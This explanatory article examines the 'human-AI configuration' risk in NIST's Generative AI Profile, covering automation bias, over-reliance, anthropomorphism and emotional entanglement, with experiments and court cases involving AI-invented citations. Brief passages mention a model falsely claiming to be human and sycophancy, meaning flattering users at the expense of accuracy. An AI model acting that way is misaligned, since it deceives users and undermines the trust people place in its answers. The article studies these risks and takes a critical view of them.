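# Human-AI configuration in NIST's Generative AI Profile: over-reliance, anthropomorphism and emotional entanglement

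## What does NIST mean by "human-AI configuration"?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "human-AI configuration" as a heading for the risks that come from how people and generative AI systems work together. Generative AI systems, such as the chatbot ChatGPT, produce text, images, audio or video on request. A person may trust such a system too much or too little, think of it as something like a human being, or become emotionally involved with it. NIST set out the category in July 2024 in voluntary guidance on twelve risks of generative AI, commonly called the Generative AI Profile (or just the Profile).

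### The framework and the Profile

NIST is a non-regulatory agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurements and technical standards. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed it to write a framework for managing the risks of AI. NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (AI RMF) on January 26, 2023. The work took 18 months, and more than 240 organisations from industry, academia, civil society and government contributed, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, an overview on the agency's resource site.

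The AI RMF has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that summarises patients' records. Under Govern, the hospital decides who is responsible for the tool and what rules staff must follow. Under Map, it works out who will read the summaries, for which decisions, and who could be harmed. Under Measure, it tests the tool, for example by checking how often the summaries are wrong and how often doctors notice. Under Manage, it responds to the results, such as by training staff, restricting the tool or dropping it. NIST explains that Govern applies at every stage of an organisation's risk management, while the other three can apply to a single system.

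A profile adapts these functions to a particular setting or technology. The one for generative AI is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), subtitled *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* and numbered NIST AI 600-1. Chloe Autio, Reva Schwartz, Jesse Dunietz, Shomik Jain, Martin Stanley, Elham Tabassi, Patrick Hall and Kamie Roberts, a mix of NIST staff and guest researchers, wrote it. It responds to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to have NIST produce a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI. NIST published a draft in spring 2024, took comments until June 2, and released the final text on July 26.

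The twelve risks are information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; confabulation (confident but false output); dangerous, violent or hateful content; data privacy; environmental impacts; harmful bias or homogenization; human-AI configuration; information integrity; information security; intellectual property; obscene, degrading or abusive content; and value chain and component integration (problems that come with parts and data from other suppliers). Section 2 of the Profile describes each risk, and the much longer section 3 suggests actions to address them. The Profile is voluntary, so an organisation can adopt all, some or none of it without penalty from NIST.

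### The definition

NIST defines human-AI configuration as "arrangements of or interactions between a human and an AI system" that can lead to the human "inappropriately anthropomorphizing" the system or experiencing "algorithmic aversion, automation bias, over-reliance, or emotional entanglement" with it.

The definition is broad enough to cover both a single conversation and a standing arrangement, such as a hospital rule that a doctor must sign off each summary. All five results happen on the human side, and none requires the system to malfunction. For example, someone can grow attached to a chatbot that works exactly as its maker intended. This is roughly why NIST treats the category separately. It notes that some risks "result from interactions between a human and an AI system" and do not come from the model alone.

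The draft text on human-AI configuration was broader and also mentioned "misalignment or mis-specification of goals", as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, pointed out in its comments (MIRI, 2024). Misalignment is the problem of a system acting against the intentions or values of the people it is meant to serve. MIRI wanted it to have its own category, but it is not among the twelve risks in the final version, and the definition of human-AI configuration no longer mentions goals. NIST says in the Profile that it included only risks with an existing evidence base and left out speculative ones from more advanced future systems. This is probably why it left out misalignment, though NIST does not mention misalignment when it explains this rule.

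NIST seems to have considered even the narrower subject immature. Alongside the draft Profile, it issued a draft plan for AI standards. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, the plan listed human-AI configuration among the topics that needed standards but required "significant foundational work".

### Section 2.7, claim by claim

NIST explains the category in section 2.7 of the Profile, in three paragraphs totaling about 160 words. That is oddly short for a subject NIST ties to six of the AI RMF's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, all except security and resilience. Part of the reason may be that the public working group that advised NIST on the Profile covered only governance, content provenance (tracing where a piece of content came from), testing before release, and the disclosure of incidents, and not how users think and feel.

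NIST begins with people who trust AI too little. Experts in other fields may not know much about how an AI system works, so NIST reasons that they may be "unnecessarily 'averse'" to it and deprive themselves or others of its benefits. This is **algorithmic aversion**, which means rejecting or avoiding a system even though using it would give better results. A lawyer is averse in this sense if she searches by hand because a search tool once missed an important case, although the tool now finds more of the relevant cases than she does. Whether a refusal counts as aversion depends on how well the tool actually performs, so a colleague who refuses a tool that invents cases is being careful.

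NIST attributes aversion to a lack of knowledge, but that is only one possible explanation. In the 2014 paper NIST links at this point, the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey traced aversion instead to people having seen an algorithm make a mistake.

NIST also describes the opposite error. Because generative AI is complex and increasingly reliable, NIST writes, people may over-rely on it or wrongly judge its output to be better than that of other sources. **Over-reliance** means depending on a system more than its actual performance warrants. A more reliable system deserves more trust, and NIST does not explain why people would come to trust it too much. One plausible reason is that people stop checking when they rarely find mistakes. If a tool gets one summary in ten wrong, a doctor who checks them all will regularly find mistakes, so she has a reason to continue.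 If it gets one in five hundred wrong, she may check for weeks, find nothing, and stop. Whether she now trusts the tool too much depends on how much the remaining errors could harm her patients, compared with the time that checking takes. Section 2.7 gives no method for making that comparison.

NIST calls this behaviour "an example of automation bias, or excessive deference to automated systems". This wording blurs automation bias with over-reliance, which NIST's own definition lists alongside it. Over-reliance is the general condition of depending too much on a system. **Automation bias** occurs in particular decisions, when someone follows a system's error or misses a problem because the system did not flag it. An example is a doctor who prescribes on the basis of a summary that wrongly states a patient has no allergies, with the full record one click away. A ward where nobody opens the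 full records any more, although the summaries still contain serious errors, has a problem of over-reliance. The desirable alternative is **appropriate reliance**, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

NIST then states, with less hedging than anywhere else in the section, that automation bias "can exacerbate other risks", and it names confabulation, bias and homogenization. The harm from confabulation does depend on how readily people defer to the system, since a false summary that nobody believes does little damage. The doctor example comes from section 2.2, on confabulation, where NIST warns that a false summary of patient information could lead to wrong diagnoses or treatments. That section also explains more fully than 2.7 why people believe false output. Systems present it confidently and may add invented reasoning or citations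 to support it. The link with bias is similar. NIST notes in section 2.6 that people may wrongly trust a system to perform equally well for every group. Speakers of a language the system handles badly could then end up worse off than if nobody had used it.

In section 2.7, NIST describes how harm could come about but does not estimate how likely it is or how serious the consequences would be. The AI RMF defines risk as a combination of the two.

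The last paragraph, a single sentence, is the most tentative. NIST writes that there "may also be concerns" about emotional entanglement, which "could lead to negative psychological impacts". NIST does not literally say that anyone has been harmed, or even that anyone is worried. It names no particular impact and does not define **emotional entanglement**. The closest thing to a contemporary definition is in Stanford Law School's *Emotional Entanglement in Generative AI* (2024), a short commentary on the draft, which equates the term with people's tendency to become emotionally attached to an AI application. Its main example is Replika, a **companion chatbot** (a conversational system for friendship, romance or emotional support). The one piece of research that NIST links here is also about Replika. The Stanford commentary adds that the outcome is harder to foresee with a general-purpose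 **AI assistant** such as ChatGPT, which people may use as a companion even though its maker intended other uses.

Attachment to a chatbot is not obviously harmful, and the term "entanglement" does not specify when it becomes so. **Emotional dependence** is a narrower condition that researchers can measure, in which a person needs the system for comfort or company and suffers without it. For example, a person might be unable to settle in the evening without the chatbot and become distressed when the service is down. Looking forward to telling it about the day shows some attachment, but not dependence by itself.

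**Anthropomorphism**, the first of the five results in the definition, does not appear in section 2.7. It means attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. A user who feels guilty about going on holiday because she thinks the chatbot will miss her is anthropomorphizing it. NIST addresses the subject in its discussion of confabulation. In a footnote, it notes that some commenters objected to the word "hallucination" because it makes a machine sound human, and it accepts that this is itself a risk. The main text adds that a language model could falsely claim to be human or to have human traits, and so deceive people about what they are talking to. The definition covers only "inappropriately" anthropomorphizing a system, which implies that some anthropomorphism is acceptable, but NIST does not indicate how much.

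The section also doesn't discuss what companies do when they build these systems. The causes NIST names are the limits of people's knowledge and the complexity and reliability of the technology. NIST doesn't mention **sycophancy**, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, though it could plausibly contribute to both over-reliance and attachment.

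### Where the Profile stands now

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which led to the Profile, in January 2025, but the Profile remained in place. That month's version of the agency's web page on the framework, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), still credited the order. The June 2026 version, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, no longer does. It still includes the July 2024 Profile, with no successor, and has a new notice that reads "The AI RMF 1.0 is being revised."

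Some of the revision is political. NIST reports that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. NIST has not announced a matching revision of the Generative AI Profile. If it made the same edits there, they would most directly affect the material on information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts, since human-AI configuration is not closely related to the subjects being removed. NIST is now preparing a different profile, on critical infrastructure, and released a concept note for it on April 7, 2026.

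On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). NIST has since replaced "AI" with "SI" in its current work. NIST's *Human-Centered SI*, a programme page updated on October 28, explains that the order does not require agencies to alter historical documents. The Profile can therefore keep its name and text, although NIST is reviewing the resource site that hosts much of its AI guidance for compliance with the order.

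The Profile is voluntary under federal law, but it has some legal weight in Texas. A chapter of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits certain uses of AI, such as deploying a system with the aim of inciting someone to self-harm. Civil penalties range from $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, plus a daily amount if the violation continues. A defendant is not liable if it discovers the violation through its own internal review while substantially complying with the Profile or another recognised risk framework. Because the statute refers to the "most recent version" of the Profile, NIST can change the terms of this defence by revising the Profile, without a vote by the Texas Legislature.

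## Why is it a risk category of its own?

The idea behind the category is older than the Profile, and slightly older than ChatGPT. It comes from NIST's work on bias.

### From bias to configurations

*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for NIST by Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), divides bias in AI into three kinds. Statistical bias comes from data and calculations, for example when a sample does not represent the population. Systemic bias comes from the ordinary rules and habits of institutions, which can put a group at a disadvantage without anyone intending it. Human bias comes from the mental shortcuts people use to make decisions, including when they read a system's output. The report's list of human biases includes "automation complacency", which is closely related to automation bias. NIST presented the report as a recommendation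 to look for sources of bias in the society around the technology as well as in data and machine learning.

Adding a person does not automatically solve a problem that people help cause. Organisations often put a "human in the loop" between a system and a decision, and assume that this person will prevent bad outcomes. Schwartz and colleagues call it "a problematic assumption" that anyone can oversee such systems effectively and objectively. A doctor, for example, knows medicine but had no part in building the tool and may have no training in supervising it. Her employer may never have told her who has the final say. She may use the system's apparent objectivity to avoid a difficult judgement or to hide her own bias. Developers, meanwhile, may assume that experts' methods have a firmer basis than they do. In the worst case, experts and developers each rely on the other to catch mistakes.

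Schwartz and colleagues conclude that relying on professionals to govern automated processes in this way is "not a viable approach", though elsewhere they allow that oversight might work with "significant procedural and cultural support". They also concede that most of the research on people working with automation was done before machine learning was widely used. The Profile's term may come partly from this report, where they describe the difficulty of "finding a configuration" that uses an expert's knowledge without replacing it. Two of the six authors, Reva Schwartz and Patrick Hall, later worked on the Profile.

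Ten months after the bias report, NIST took up the subject in Appendix C of its *AI RMF 1.0*. There, a configuration is essentially a division of labour between people and an AI system, from fully manual to fully autonomous. The system can make a decision itself, pass it to a human expert, or give a human decision-maker an additional opinion. NIST does not assume that every system needs a supervisor, since a model that improves video compression, for example, may need none.

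NIST also notes in the appendix that, in some tasks that depend on perception, an AI system can amplify a person's biases, so that the two together make more biased decisions than either would alone. A well-organised pair can instead do better because each makes up for the other's weaknesses. NIST gives no figures for either outcome and treats the subject as one for further research. It wants studies of whether people have the power and incentive to challenge a system's output, and it suggests collecting data on how often and why they overrule it.

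NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls for policies that "define and differentiate roles and responsibilities" for human-AI configurations and for oversight (GOVERN 3.2). A hospital could meet this by writing down who checks the summaries, what they check them against, and who may overrule the tool or switch it off. NIST also asks organisations to assess whether operators are proficient with the system (MAP 3.4) and to define how oversight will work (MAP 3.5).

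GOVERN 3.2 is oddly placed under a heading on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. That heading is likely to change in the current revision because of the White House's instruction to remove such references. The sentence on roles does not depend on the heading, so NIST could keep it and move it elsewhere.

### Why testing the model is not enough

A small calculation shows why NIST has reason to separate the risks of an interaction from those of the model alone.

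Suppose a hospital's tool gets 5 in 100 summaries wrong. A doctor who catches 80% of the errors leaves 1 in 100 summaries wrong, while a doctor using the same tool who catches 20% leaves 4 in 100 wrong. The hospital then buys a better tool, which gets only 2 in 100 wrong. The first doctor now rarely finds a mistake, so she checks less carefully and catches only 10% of them. That leaves 1.8 in 100 summaries wrong, nearly twice as many as when she carefully checked the worse tool.

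| System's error rate | Share of errors the reader catches | Errors that get through, per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 1.0 |
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 2% | 10% | 1.8 |
| 2% | 50% | 1.0 |

If *e* is the system's error rate and *c* is the share of errors the reader catches, errors get through at a rate of *e* × (1 − *c*). The last row gives the break-even point, where the reader catches half of the new tool's errors. She must catch more than that for fewer errors to get through than when she carefully checked the old tool. A vendor who tests the tool alone will correctly report that errors fell from 5% to 2%, but can't tell that the hospital's results got worse.

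These numbers are invented, and experiments would have to show how often people actually defer to wrong output. *c* could fall even if the doctor stayed just as careful, because a better tool may have eliminated the obvious mistakes and left the subtle ones. *c* also depends on how much time she has and how easily she can open the full record. A hospital therefore cannot learn *c* by testing the tool and the doctor separately.

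The formula leaves out algorithmic aversion. Suppose the careful doctor also distrusts the old tool, rejects 2 of its 95 correct summaries and replaces them with wrong ones of her own. Her error rate rises from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100, which is higher than the inattentive doctor's rate with the new tool. The formula also counts every error as equally harmful, although a wrong allergy matters more than a wrong postcode.

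The calculation doesn't help with emotional entanglement, since there may be no error to catch. The argument there is that people differ. The same chatbot could be a pastime for one user and something another cannot sleep without, so testing its replies alone would not show whether it is harmful.

### A puzzling footnote

NIST does not apply this reasoning consistently. In footnote 5 of the Profile, it offers "one possible way" to group the twelve risks, based partly on an international scientific report on AI safety published by the UK government. The groups are technical risks from malfunction, "misuse by humans (or malicious use)", and risks to society or the wider ecosystem. NIST puts human-AI configuration in the misuse group, alongside information about weapons of mass destruction and abusive sexual imagery.

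Most harms in this category can occur without bad intent. A doctor who believes a false summary is using the tool for its intended purpose, and so is someone who becomes attached to a chatbot sold as a companion. Some cases are malicious, such as when a fraudster uses a chatbot to win a lonely person's trust and then asks for money, but NIST does not mention them in section 2.7.

The footnote is inconsistent with the main text even if NIST means "misuse" broadly. The broad reading does make the footnote less strange, because the main text refers to misuse and unsafe repurposing by people, "adversarial or not", which could include a lawyer who innocently treats a chatbot as a legal database. But the same sentence names interactions between people and systems as a separate source of risk.

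The problem is probably the borrowed scheme, because none of its three groups fits a case where someone relies too much on a system that works as designed. There is no malfunction and no attacker, and the harm may affect only one person. NIST says that some risks cut across the groups, and it lists data privacy under all three, but it lists human-AI configuration only under misuse.

The grouping is optional, so it may do little practical damage. But an organisation that used it to assign work might give the category to the team that looks for abusive users and blocks their accounts. That team would have little reason to visit a ward where nobody opens the full records any more.

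### Does the category hold together?

Even if the argument about pairs is right, NIST may have drawn the category badly, because the definition joins different kinds of things. Over-reliance and automation bias are errors of judgement. Anthropomorphism is also something a person does, but it depends heavily on design, since a company chooses whether to give its system a name, a voice and a personality. Emotional entanglement is a state of feeling. A hospital can measure automation bias by planting errors in summaries and counting how many the doctors catch, but that test would not measure a teenager's distress when a chatbot is offline.

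The remedies also differ, and they may conflict. A prominent warning that the tool makes mistakes might persuade a trusting doctor to check more, but it might also lead a distrustful doctor to stop using a tool that would have helped her.

Human-AI configuration also overlaps a good deal with confabulation. Deference is part of both categories, since false output does harm mainly when people believe it. If a doctor prescribes the wrong drug because of a false summary, the hospital could record the incident under either category. Another hospital might choose the other one, which would make comparing their records misleading.

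Finally, the argument about pairs may be too broad. If a risk belonged in this category whenever its harm depended on a person as well as a system, most of the twelve risks would belong in it. Disinformation, for example, does little harm if nobody believes it, and instructions for making a weapon do none unless someone follows them.

The calculation suggests a reply to the objection that the categories overlap. Confabulation largely determines *e*, and human-AI configuration largely determines *c*. The harm depends on both, so one incident can reasonably belong to both categories, but each risk takes different work to reduce. Engineers can make a model more accurate without knowing who will read its output. Whether anyone checks that output depends on deadlines, staffing and screen design, much of which the hospital controls. An organisation that tracked only confabulation could meet every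 accuracy target without examining whether anyone checks the output.

NIST could also answer the objection that the argument applies to other risks, but it would have to narrow its wording. In the cases distinctive to human-AI configuration, the user's own judgement or feelings go wrong without anyone planning it. With weapons or disinformation, somebody usually intends the harm, or the victim is someone other than the user.

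Grouping problems of judgement with problems of emotion is harder to defend. The best defence is probably that these problems can cause one another. People may trust a system more because it seems human, and rely on it or become attached to it because they trust it. If so, a company that studied each effect separately could miss their common cause.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), from a group based largely at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), combines these risks in a similar way. It sorts 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks into seven domains. One domain is human-computer interaction, which is separate from misinformation and from malicious actors and misuse. Its first part, "overreliance and unsafe use", covers people who anthropomorphize, trust or rely on AI systems in ways that lead to "emotional or material dependence". Its second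 part is loss of human agency and autonomy, as when people delegate key decisions and come to feel disempowered. NIST's definition does not include this second part, but it does include algorithmic aversion, which the repository's descriptions of the two parts do not mention.

This moderately supports NIST's choice. Slattery and colleagues built their scheme by adapting an earlier taxonomy to the frameworks they had collected. The scheme is good evidence that other people who classify AI risks find the division useful, but it does not establish that the risks within the domain share causes or remedies.

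The MIT group also classified the risks by whether the cause was a human, an AI system, or "other". The last class makes up 21% of the risks they coded, but it includes risks whose cause was unclear in the original source as well as those from human-AI interaction, so interaction accounts for less than 21%. Slattery and colleagues remark that existing taxonomies rarely explain how such interactions produce harm, a criticism that also applies to section 2.7.

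### How serious do experts think it is?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the MIT categories as the starting point for a survey of 272 experts, who assessed 24 risks over the next five years. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, see each other's answers, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025.

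Each expert rated severity by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Experts rated only the risks they knew well, and 111 claimed expertise in over-reliance and unsafe use. This risk ranked 20th of 24 in severity, but eighth when everyone on the panel chose up to three risks that concerned them most.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may seem more salient, or that experts care about harms the severity scale does not fully capture. The second explanation seems especially plausible here. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, damage to infrastructure and loss of privacy, but not psychological harm. An expert worried about emotional dependence could count it only if it led to a harm on the list, such as a suicide.

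The overlap with confabulation may also have lowered the ranking. "False or misleading information" was a separate item, ranked fifth for severity, and its description included harm to people who make decisions based on false beliefs. An expert could therefore have counted the doctor with the false summary there. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 24 risks overlap. They also put trust, anthropomorphism and emotional dependence into a single item, so it's impossible to tell from the ranking which of these the experts had in mind.

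On average, the experts gave every risk, including the lowest-ranked, at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These estimates assume that governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Even 5% seems high for over-reliance. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated forecasts, and that specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting do.

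The study is not fully independent of earlier work. It shares several researchers with the MIT repository, and its many co-authors include Reva Schwartz, lead author of NIST's bias report. It is therefore more useful as a record of what specialists worry about than as separate evidence that the category is sound.

The panel rated health care as highly vulnerable to over-reliance. One expert's reason was that, as in the example of the better tool, people lose their suspicion of "nearly accurate" generative systems over time and trust them for everything, although the systems can still make very large errors. Another argued that companies deploying a model can ignore effective ways of reducing over-reliance and have incentives to do so. For most of the 24 risks, the panel assigned primary responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards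 bodies. It considered users among the most vulnerable and gave them much less responsibility, which is hard to reconcile with NIST's decision to classify over-reliance as misuse by humans.

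## Why do people accept wrong answers from AI, and how often?

The hospital calculation used an invented number for the share of errors that a reader catches. Psychologists have been measuring that share since the 1990s, at first in simulated cockpits.

### Commission and omission

Automation bias takes two forms. An **error of commission** is following a wrong recommendation even though other available information contradicts it, as when the doctor believes the summary's false statement about allergies. An **error of omission** is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, if the tool also highlights dangerous drug combinations but misses one, the doctor may not notice it herself.

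Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on the subject in 1999, and Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Across the flights, 100 events required them to press a button, for example when a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. They knew the aid could fail and the gauges and map were always right. The aid displayed nothing for six events, and for another six it recommended something that the instruments contradicted.

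Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed only 0.18, or 3%, so the events were easy to notice for anyone looking. The students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations on average, or 65%, and only one student followed none of them.

The aid was right 94% of the time, but these students estimated its accuracy at about 82% on average. People can therefore accept errors even from a system whose reliability they underestimate, if they don't check it when it fails.

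The students had little at stake, but professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system gave a false engine fire warning. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available, but virtually all of them shut down the engine anyway. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that this message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

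### Why reliable systems get less checking

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues describe automation bias as the use of automated cues as a mental shortcut, a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Their description doesn't explain why people take the shortcut in some situations and not in others.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) offers an explanation based on attention. A person with several tasks cannot watch everything, so she moves her attention from a system that is nearly always right to tasks that need it more. Nothing goes wrong for a while, which seems to confirm that checking less is safe, so she checks even less. When the system makes a mistake, her attention is elsewhere. Researchers call this reduced monitoring **complacency**. Parasuraman and Manzey found that it occurs when manual tasks compete with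 the automated one for attention. On their account, complacency and automation bias are overlapping effects of the same process.

If this is right, the doctor with the better summarising tool may be dividing her time sensibly, given what she has seen so far, rather than being lazy or gullible. But what she has seen is a poor guide to rare errors.

One of Skitka's results fits the simplest version of this account poorly. If students with the aid had shifted their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have followed the target better than students without it. They did not, and they found the experiment just as difficult. Besides saved effort, Skitka proposed that people may treat a computer as a group member who shares responsibility, or defer to it as an authority. People tend to work less hard in a group. Aviation Today adds that a pilot who has not been following events closely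 may doubt himself more than he doubts the computer.

Several of these causes could operate at once, and the right remedy depends on which ones do. Giving a doctor fewer patients might help if she lacks the attention to check the AI's answers, but it would help much less if she assumes that catching errors is the vendor's job.

### What generative AI changes

The simulator's aid displayed short prompts about a few kinds of event, and the student could check each one against a gauge. Errors from generative systems are harder to recognise. NIST explains that these systems produce output resembling the statistical patterns of their training data, and this output can look right even when it is false. An invented court case, for example, can have believable parties, a real court and a correctly formatted citation.

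A chatbot can also supply reasons for a wrong answer. Someone who asks for an explanation and gets a tidy list of steps may feel that she has checked the answer, although the explanation came from the same chatbot. In *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation*, Economides, Sacher and colleagues (2026) suggest that people may give too much weight to elaborate responses because they seem to reflect effort. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't test this. A human-like style may add to the effect.

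A chatbot also has no fixed task. The students saw 100 similar events and could form a rough idea of how often the aid failed. Someone who asks a chatbot about a recipe, a tax rule and the dose of a medicine learns little about whether the dose is right from how good the recipe was. A pilot can also check a gauge, while a chatbot user may never discover that an answer was wrong.

Some specialised legal research tools retrieve real documents before they answer, which should reduce hallucination. *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), from UNC Law Library, reports that a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues found that such tools still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. A lawyer would have been wrong to assume that retrieval had solved the problem, though newer tools may do better.

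### Experiments with chatbots

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how often people follow a chatbot's errors. They used seven puzzles that tempt people into a wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10.

In their first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong, so they had only a limited ability to tell the difference.

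The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. People working alone got only 46% of the puzzles right, so many of those who followed the chatbot to the tempting answer would probably have chosen it anyway. The change in accuracy is a better measure. Participants with access to the chatbot got 71% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points compared with working alone. People consulted the chatbot on only 53% of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong, so the drop where they did consult it may have been about 27 points, assuming that having it available didn't affect their accuracy on the rest.

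Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, though about half of its answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to receive more wrong answers.

In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback. They still accepted more than half, even though the feedback repeatedly showed them that the chatbot made mistakes. Outside a laboratory, people rarely get such prompt feedback.

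Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone uses a tool for a limited task, such as a calculator for a sum, but keeps control of the reasoning. The distinction is useful, but their experiments don't measure scrutiny directly. They count a participant as surrendering whenever she consults the chatbot and follows its wrong answer, even if she read the explanation carefully and found it convincing.

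People can also avoid error by admitting they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice discourages this, in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer. They chose details that rarely appear in online text, so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

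In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the model declined 6%. A later experiment also measured confidence and accuracy. With access to AI, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. When participants won or lost 10 cents per answer, they asked for advice slightly less often and got more answers right, but they remained less accurate than people without AI. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines. Without money at stake, people shown this advice declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% for people without AI.

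Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants' reliance on the model can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But the decision to rely on it may still have been reasonable, since participants had no obvious reason to suspect that the questions had been chosen to defeat the model, and chatbots can answer many questions about films. When the researchers tried three stronger models (GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash), they were often right, but all three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Even with a much better model, a user could get several correct answers in a row and have no warning of the wrong one.

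*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group's recommendations were free of errors, while the researchers had inserted errors into three of the other group's six.

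Physicians given error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those given flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, against 76.1% for the flawed-advice group. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the first-choice gap in the flawed cases was about 29 points, twice the overall gap. About 70% of the physicians in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so training did not deter them from using it.

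Besides being small, the trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so the gap could reflect harm from bad advice, benefit from good advice, or both. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, which did include people working alone, right advice helped more than wrong advice hurt. The trial is good evidence that physicians' accuracy depends on the advice they receive, even after training, but it doesn't establish that they would have done better with no advice.

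All these experimenters decided how often the system would be wrong, and some made its errors especially tempting. We therefore can't infer from their results how often people accept wrong answers in ordinary use.

### Invented cases in court

Court filings are one of the few places where unchecked AI output leaves a public record. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Researcher Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, has since collected similar decisions from around the world. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that the database held about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, around 90% of them from that year. By October 10, 2026, it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill,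 a software vendor that has analysed the database.

The total roughly tripled in less than ten months. Hicks (2026) writes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most cases involve people representing themselves. They may not know how to look up a case, so their errors are weaker evidence of automation bias than a lawyer's. When a lawyer files an invented citation, it is close to a textbook error of commission, because a quick search would usually expose it.

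Experienced professionals can also accept wrong answers from AI. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior prosecutor in England who cited a non-existent case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search. If so, she may not have intended to consult AI, like the participants who saw the model's advice automatically.

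The database is strong evidence that the problem is widespread, but it can't show how often people fail to check. It leaves out filings in which someone used AI and verified the result, and those in which nobody noticed the error. The number of cases could also rise even as lawyers became more careful, because more of them use AI. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Changes in how courts and researchers look for cases also affect the count. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) examined lawyers' cases from the database and warned that its sample should not be considered comprehensive because new cases were arriving so fast. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) combines confirmed cases with suspected ones.

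### Losing the ability to check

People may also lose knowledge, or never acquire it, if an AI system does the work for them. Later errors would then be harder to catch, even for someone who was trying.

The most discussed medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and may use AI to highlight suspicious growths. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in about 28% of these examinations before and about 22% after.

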